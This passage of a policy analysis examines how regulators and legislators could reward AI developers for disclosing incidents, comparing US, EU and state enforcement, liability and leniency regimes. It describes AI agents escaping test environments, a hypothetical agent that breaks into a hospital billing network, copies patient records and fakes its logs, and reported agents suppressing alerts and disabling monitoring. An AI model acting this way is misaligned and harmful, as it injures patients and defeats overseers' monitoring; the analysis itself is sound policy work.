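The department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the White House group, could help with this. The department set it up under a memorandum of 13 October, made public on 5 November. The Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General lead it, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it. National Law Review describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI and preventing the department's offices from interfering with one another. On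 request, prosecutors should tell the task force when they seek to open an investigation, and again before they seek charges or finalise a settlement.

The new body could notice when one office was about to promise leniency and another was preparing charges over the same incident, though the memorandum does not appear to give it a veto over cases. National Law Review adds that the notification process gives defence lawyers another place to make their case. That would be especially useful to a developer seeking a single agreement with the whole department.

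The new body must also write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures. That guidance could define when a developer has discovered an incident and how soon it must report it. National Law Review's account of the memorandum mentions no plans for self-disclosure. The stated targets are foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that misuse AI for fraud or other unlawful ends. Developers that lose control of their own models may therefore not be a priority.

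#### A discount that Congress wrote

Developers that sell to the government also risk liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly obtains federal money through false statements owes three times the government's losses, plus penalties for each claim. A developer might break this law by billing an agency for a securely tested model after skipping the tests.

This act contains its own leniency rule. A court may reduce the damages from three times the losses to as little as twice the losses if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation. If the government lost $10 million, disclosure could cut the damages from $30 million to $20 million. This is a rather weak reason to confess because, leaving other costs aside, a one-third discount makes disclosure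 cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds.

The rule also shows that legislation can leave a developer uncertain of leniency. Congress wrote that a court "may" grant the discount, so a company that meets every condition could still have to pay the full amount.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC protects investors, so its interest in a misbehaving model depends on what the developer told them. It has had authority over Google's parent company, Microsoft and Meta for years, and Hoefer notes that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. A developer could commit securities fraud if it assured investors that its test environments were secure while its engineers knew that agents kept escaping them. Private companies that sell shares can commit the same offence.

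Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so if one company's agent broke into another's servers, the rule would be more likely to require a report from the victim than from the developer.

The SEC has rewarded candour since 2001, when it explained in the Seaboard Report why it had taken no action against a company whose employee had falsified its accounts. It considers whether a company policed itself, reported the offence, repaired the damage and cooperated. This cooperation credit ranges from a smaller fine to no action at all, but the SEC expressly declined in the report to promise leniency in any particular case.

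A developer can get a firmer commitment by signing an agreement with the SEC. In a cooperation agreement, the SEC's enforcement staff promise only to recommend credit to the commissioners, who may refuse. A non-prosecution agreement that the commissioners have approved is much safer. Neither agreement prevents the Justice Department from prosecuting.

| Enforcer | What it can impose | Published reward for disclosure | What a developer could rely on |
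|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Long-term orders, and fines mainly for breaking an order or specific rule | No general policy | A final order |
| Justice Department, criminal cases | Criminal fines and forfeiture | No prosecution, or up to 75% off the fine | A signed agreement |
| Justice Department, False Claims Act | Triple damages plus penalties | Damages as low as double | A court's discretion under the statute |
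| SEC | Fines and orders | Case-by-case credit | An agreement approved by the commissioners |

The Environmental Protection Agency makes companies a more useful offer. Since 2000 it has waived the punitive part of a civil fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and normally fix it within 60. It can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and it excludes repeated or seriously harmful violations. Like the Justice Department's policy, this is guidance and not a binding rule. But it sets out what companies must do and what they will get, and it doesn't depend on a company having accomplices who might confess first. If the FTC wanted to act on the task force's recommendation, it would do better to adapt this scheme than to suspend enforcement for a year.

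### What Congress could settle

Unlike the task force, Congress could pass a statute that binds every federal agency at once, defines which incidents qualify, and limits what states and private claimants may do with a report. The statute could also keep protecting earlier reports after the scheme expired.

Congress's hardest choice would be whether to protect only the report or also the facts in it. The limit in the 2022 law on cyber incident reports covers only information that a government obtained solely through a report, so an agency can still act on the same facts if it finds them another way. If Congress copied this rule for AI, the FTC could not build a case on a developer's report, but it might demand the underlying logs and use those. Protecting the facts as well would give developers much more confidence, but Congress would then need an exception for reckless or deliberate conduct.

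Current proposals focus on making developers disclose more. Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, to widen incident reporting. According to Politico's account, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, her changes also include disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. The revised bill would override state AI laws only where they are less strict. The changes described in the published summary do not include a limit on using a report against the developer that filed it.

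The Great American AI Act would obtain the same information through audits. It would require frontier developers to hire auditors licensed under a scheme run by CAISI, who would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own framework (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version introduced in Congress would oblige developers to take whatever steps the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. This would be good for safety, but enforcers could also use an auditor's finding that precautions were inadequate as excellent evidence for a penalty. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to argue with their auditors, unless the final bill limited how enforcers could use such findings.

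In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to shield developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. This would help a developer whose customer used a chatbot to commit fraud, but would not obviously help one whose agent broke into a server unprompted. Developers would get the shield whether or not they disclosed anything.

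Congress has still not extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the long term. Faegre Drinker (2026) had warned companies about the act's September 2026 expiry date, but the act evidently stayed in force, because Reuters reported in November that it would expire in December. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the act also shields companies' defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance rules.

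The new Congress may be more active, since Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They will still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A law on AI incidents would therefore need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature. Democrats and the administration could agree on a bill that gives Democrats mandatory reporting in exchange for limits on how the reports are used. The two measures fit together quite well, because the limits would make developers less afraid of having to report.

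### The dispute over limited liability

Supporters of limited liability argue that the government needs information that companies will not volunteer if disclosing it would hurt them. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, applies this argument to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse where AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators share newly found weaknesses. Gold Eagle also depends on companies sharing how their models behave, and FDD expects them to hesitate if doing so creates liability. The argument is strongest for near-misses, which outsiders are least likely to discover.

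Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, is one of the bluntest critics of a liability exemption for AI developers. He told a House committee in September that the government should not grant one, because the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He called an exemption "a blank check", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. His department helps run Gold Eagle, so he knows that officials depend on companies' cooperation, but he still considers liability more important.

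Bessent was responding to a broader idea than leniency. He said developers were offering to slow down in exchange for a waiver. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan that asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry worked out voluntary standards. That waiver would protect companies when they talk to each other but would not reduce the penalty for an incident. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI, which is much closer to what Bessent opposed.

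His objection is persuasive against relief for every developer, which would reduce the penalty for carelessness without rewarding disclosure. It is weaker against a policy under which a regulator waives its own fine for a prompt report but leaves the developer liable to anyone its model harmed. The developer would still have a financial reason to prevent break-ins. It would have less reason to prevent near-misses, because they give nobody a claim for damages. The regulator should therefore probably require the developer to fix the problem before waiving the fine.

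Other critics doubt that voluntary reporting can work, however generous the terms. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, says companies' voluntary reports are not enough and wants mandatory reporting, backed by the power to investigate serious incidents. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory reporting, liability rules for AI, and government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026 without any promise of leniency, so an agency that offers it may forgo penalties in return for reports it would have received anyway.

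Whether leniency prompts a disclosure depends on the developer. A company preparing to sell shares may disclose an incident anyway because hiding it from investors would be too risky. A company that has found an old break-in nobody else noticed might stay silent without leniency. An agency cannot easily tell the two apart, but it can limit unnecessary leniency by rewarding only what the law does not already require, such as reporting a near-miss or disclosing an incident well before the deadline.

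## Enforcers and claimants whom the promise does not bind

An authority that waives its own penalty in return for a disclosure usually cannot stop others from acting on what was disclosed. Suppose that in February 2027 a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover discovers that, a month earlier, an agent it was testing got into the network of a company that handles billing for hospitals in Europe and the United States. The agent copied 100,000 patients' records, and several hospitals had to postpone treatment. The agent also faked parts of its logs, so the developer noticed nothing at the time. The developer had promised in its safety framework that a person would review such tests, but nobody reviewed this one.

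In this hypothetical case, the European Commission and California's attorney general have each promised immunity under their AI laws, and both keep their word. The agent's deception was serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. The developer tells the AI Office on the second day after the discovery and California on the tenth.

### Other regulators in Europe

National AI regulators would have few grounds to act. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so national regulators could fine the developer only over an AI system, such as a recruitment tool it sells. The maximum fine for most breaches is the same as the Commission's. National regulators would probably have no case over a model that escaped during testing.

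Data-protection regulators are a bigger threat. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can fine a company up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for breaking basic rules, such as the requirement to have a legal basis for handling personal data. For this developer the limit is €1.2 billion, a third more than the Commission could impose. The developer could argue that it never chose to collect the patients' records and so was not responsible for them under the GDPR. That argument would be much weaker if the developer kept the records after finding them.

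The GDPR requires regulators to consider whether a company notified them and how well it cooperated, so the developer could expect some credit, though not immunity. The EU's rule against punishing a company twice for the same conduct might not protect the developer. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice ruled that two authorities could pursue a company over the same facts under laws with different aims if the rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated, and the combined penalties were proportionate.

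### Other American states

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with almost the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislators cut that state's maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The table compares the three laws, using New York State Senate's *S. 8828* for New York's text and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois's.

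| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but duties on frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives an incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | The same as New York |
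| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |

The developer in the example told California on the tenth day, well within that state's limit. If it had told nobody in New York or Illinois by then, it was already a week late in both, and its report to California would be evidence of an offence in those two states. A developer that wanted to negotiate leniency everywhere before disclosing would have three days to do it.

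In Illinois the report goes straight to the official who can sue, while in New York the receiving office must consider passing it to the attorney general. If the late report and the skipped review each counted as one violation, New York could seek up to $4 million. Illinois could probably seek only $1 million, for the late report, because the developer would have no duty there to follow a framework until 2028. These are small sums for a company of this size, and general consumer protection laws could cost it far more.

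California has already used its general laws in this way. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, claiming it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law, which bans unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53's limit on penalties does not apply to those claims. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation with no overall limit, and a court may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

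Bonta could therefore still sue the developer in the example if its immunity covered only SB 53. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the unfair competition law, so the developer would want an agreement that clearly bound them too.

Bonta's complaint also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's October announcement that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same problem and that it had been transparent, pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published.

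Other developers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, fuller answers might have led Bonta to treat OpenAI more leniently, although he is not known to have offered leniency.

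Attorneys general elsewhere have similar powers. In October eight of them sued OpenAI under state laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Their complaints mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, but a state could use the same laws against a developer that falsely claimed to run secure tests. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints but filed separately. A settlement with one would not bind the other seven. Attorneys general often settle jointly, so a developer could eventually seek a single agreement with many states, but it could hardly get them all to sign within 72 hours.

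### People harmed, shareholders and staff

The billing company, the hospitals and the patients could all sue the developer. The New York and Illinois laws expressly give private claimants no right to sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. But all three laws preserve other legal remedies, so a patient could sue for negligence and cite the skipped review as evidence of carelessness. Compensation for negligence is usually uncapped, and an American jury can add punitive damages if it decides the developer knowingly ignored a danger.

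Any European patients could seek compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss, if the developer was responsible for the data. If there were 60,000 of them and each received €500, the developer would owe €30 million. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes software producers liable for injury, property damage and lost data even without proof of negligence, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would help someone harmed by a released model more than the patients in this example.

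Some claimants want something other than money. Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to make them suspend AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The article is a second-hand account in a Russian trade publication, so its details may be unreliable. If the account is right, Anthropic was sued despite its unusually frank disclosures.

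Shareholders could sue if the developer had misled them about its testing. Their damages would also have no fixed maximum. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and its shares fall by 1% when it discloses the truth. If investors who bought during the deception hold a tenth of the shares, they have lost about $1 billion. They would probably settle for much less, but even a small fraction would exceed the state penalties. Early disclosure reduces this liability, because fewer people buy shares while they are being misled.

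Employees could also bring claims. A safety engineer who was fired for warning managers about the unreviewed tests could sue under SB 53's whistleblower rules. If she showed that her warning had contributed to the dismissal, the developer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway (Goodwin, 2025). The developer's own report could help her prove that she had been right.

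### How the report reaches them

SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, so a patient's lawyer cannot get one through a public records request. But the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. It does not require them to consider whether the recipient might penalise the developer. The records exemption might not apply to a volunteered report of a near miss, because it covers only reports of critical safety incidents and certain other documents.

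Under Articles 8 and 9 of the EU's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, a developer that volunteers documents accepts that the Commission may show them to a party it is investigating. If the disclosure led the Commission to investigate a rival with the same flaw, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the developer's documents in full, but could not show them to the rival or use them outside AI Act proceedings related to the case. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, when the harm from showing it would outweigh the rival's need to see it.

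Neither law bars an authority from using a report against the developer that filed it. SB 53 contains no such limit, and the limits in the European Commission's regulation apply to people who gain access to the Commission's files. Article 8(5) of the regulation leaves the Commission itself free to use information it needs to prove an infringement. A developer that volunteers an admission may even be worse off than one that waits for questions. In competition cases, EU courts let the Commission use an admission that a company volunteered, although the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement.

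As an example of a limit on use, Germany's data protection act lets authorities use a company's data breach notice in fining proceedings against it only if the company consents. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law permits this rule, and regulators can still rely on evidence they obtain elsewhere. Even so, the developer in the example might have better protection for a breach notice to a German data protection regulator than for its report to the AI Office.

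In an American lawsuit, private claimants can demand the developer's own copy of what it disclosed, along with its logs, even if the authority's copy is exempt from public records law. The developer should also be careful about giving an authority its lawyers' analysis of what went wrong. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company that shares privileged documents with the government cannot then withhold them from private claimants as privileged.

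The warnings the developer ought to send would also spread news of the incident. Once the billing company knew about the intrusion, it would have to tell the hospitals, and the European hospitals would normally have 72 hours to tell their data-protection regulators. Those regulators would therefore know within days, even if the AI Office and California told nobody.

### How competition law reduced the problem

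Cartel members had similar fears about confessing, since a company could escape the fine and then be sued by customers who used its confession as evidence. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), the Court of Justice left national courts to decide case by case whether claimants could see leniency documents, so companies could not know when they confessed who would eventually read the confession.

The EU's Damages Directive of 2014 removed most of that uncertainty. National courts may never order anyone to hand over a leniency statement. Claimants can still obtain documents that existed before the investigation, such as emails between the cartel members.

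The directive also limits what the company with immunity has to pay. Suppose four companies with equal sales form a cartel that costs their customers €400 million. Normally the customers can claim the whole €400 million from any one of the four, which then has to recover the others' shares. The company with immunity usually has to compensate only its own customers, which here means paying €100 million. It has to pay the others' customers only if they cannot get full compensation from the rest of the cartel.

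In the United States, cartel victims can claim three times their losses, so each member of a similar cartel could owe up to $1.2 billion. The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA) reduces this liability for a company that has leniency from the Justice Department and cooperates satisfactorily with the victims. It then owes only the actual losses from its own sales, which in this example are $100 million. The victims get its documents and witnesses, which help them win against the other members. Congress made the act permanent in 2020.

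Both laws can be generous to a company that confesses because the other cartel members still owe the rest of the money. The developer whose agent entered the billing company has no accomplices, so if a law halved what it owed, the patients would lose half their compensation.

The protection for leniency statements would transfer to AI much more easily. A court could refuse to order disclosure of the developer's report while still giving claimants the logs, which existed before the report. Without the report, though, claimants could struggle to find the relevant entries in logs that might contain millions. A law that protected reports should therefore also require the developer to tell each victim when the agent entered, what it did and which data it took.

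### What would need new legislation

An authority can limit its own use of a disclosure without new legislation, but only legislators can bar other parties' claims or stop courts from ordering disclosure.

| Protection for the developer | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The authority does not use the report to pursue other offences | A Commission notice could promise this | An attorney general could promise it in a signed agreement |
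| The authority does not pass the report on | The Commission could promise this where EU law leaves it a choice | California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services could promise it, because SB 53 makes sharing optional |
| The authority hears the report orally, leaving no written copy for claimants to demand | The Commission already does this for cartels and could extend it | An attorney general could adopt the practice, except for written reports the law requires |
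| Courts cannot order disclosure of the report | New EU legislation | A federal statute, or separate state statutes for state courts |
| The developer owes less in damages | New EU or national legislation | New federal or state legislation |
| Other regulators cannot impose penalties | New EU legislation | An act of Congress, or agreements with each regulator |

Promises not to share reports would need an exception for emergencies. If California learned that an agent still had access to a hospital's systems in Nevada, it ought to warn federal officials whatever it had promised the developer.

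Congress is already considering the Great American AI Act, whose June 2026 draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's rules for frontier models closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would therefore mostly exchange three similar sets of duties for one, which would simplify disclosure. But laws on negligence and unfair competition do not specifically regulate AI development, so the claims that could cost a developer most would probably survive.

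### Whether victims should bear the cost

Victims should not lose compensation because a developer confessed. If an intrusion delays a patient's operation, the patient suffers the same harm whether the developer or a journalist reveals it, and the patient never agreed to the developer's bargain with a regulator. An authority can preserve victims' compensation by waiving only public penalties, as the US Justice Department's self-disclosure policy does.

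This is fair to victims, but it makes the promise less valuable to the developer. Let *D* be the compensation that the developer would owe if the incident became known, with *F* again the full fine and *p* the chance of discovery. Silence costs *p*(*F* + *D*) on average. Disclosure with full immunity still costs *D*, so it is cheaper only if

$$D < \frac{pF}{1-p}$$

If the chance of discovery is 20%, immunity from a €900 million fine makes disclosure worthwhile when victims' claims total less than €225 million. For immunity from a single $1 million penalty under SB 53, the limit is $250,000, so that immunity would seldom be enough for an incident with many victims.

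Legislators could make disclosure more attractive by copying part of ACPERA and removing punitive damages while keeping compensation for actual losses. Victims might also benefit. Suppose they have lost 50 million and a jury would award another 150 million in punitive damages. If the developer stays silent and the chance of discovery is 20%, they can expect 40 million on average. They would get 50 million if the new law persuaded the developer to disclose.

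That exchange benefits victims only when the chance of discovery is low, in this case below 25%. In the hospital example, patients would probably be worse off, because hospitals that have had to postpone treatment will investigate why. Punitive damages also deter recklessness, so legislators would have to exclude reckless developers from the protection. A developer would then have to disclose before knowing whether a jury would consider it reckless, and developers with the most to confess would be the least confident that they were protected.

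A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by waiving its fine only if the developer compensates the victims. The Commission could waive the €900 million fine on condition that the developer promptly paid the patients' and hospitals' actual losses, without requiring them to give up any other claim. The patients might then receive money within months, instead of having to prove in court what an agent did inside a billing company's network.
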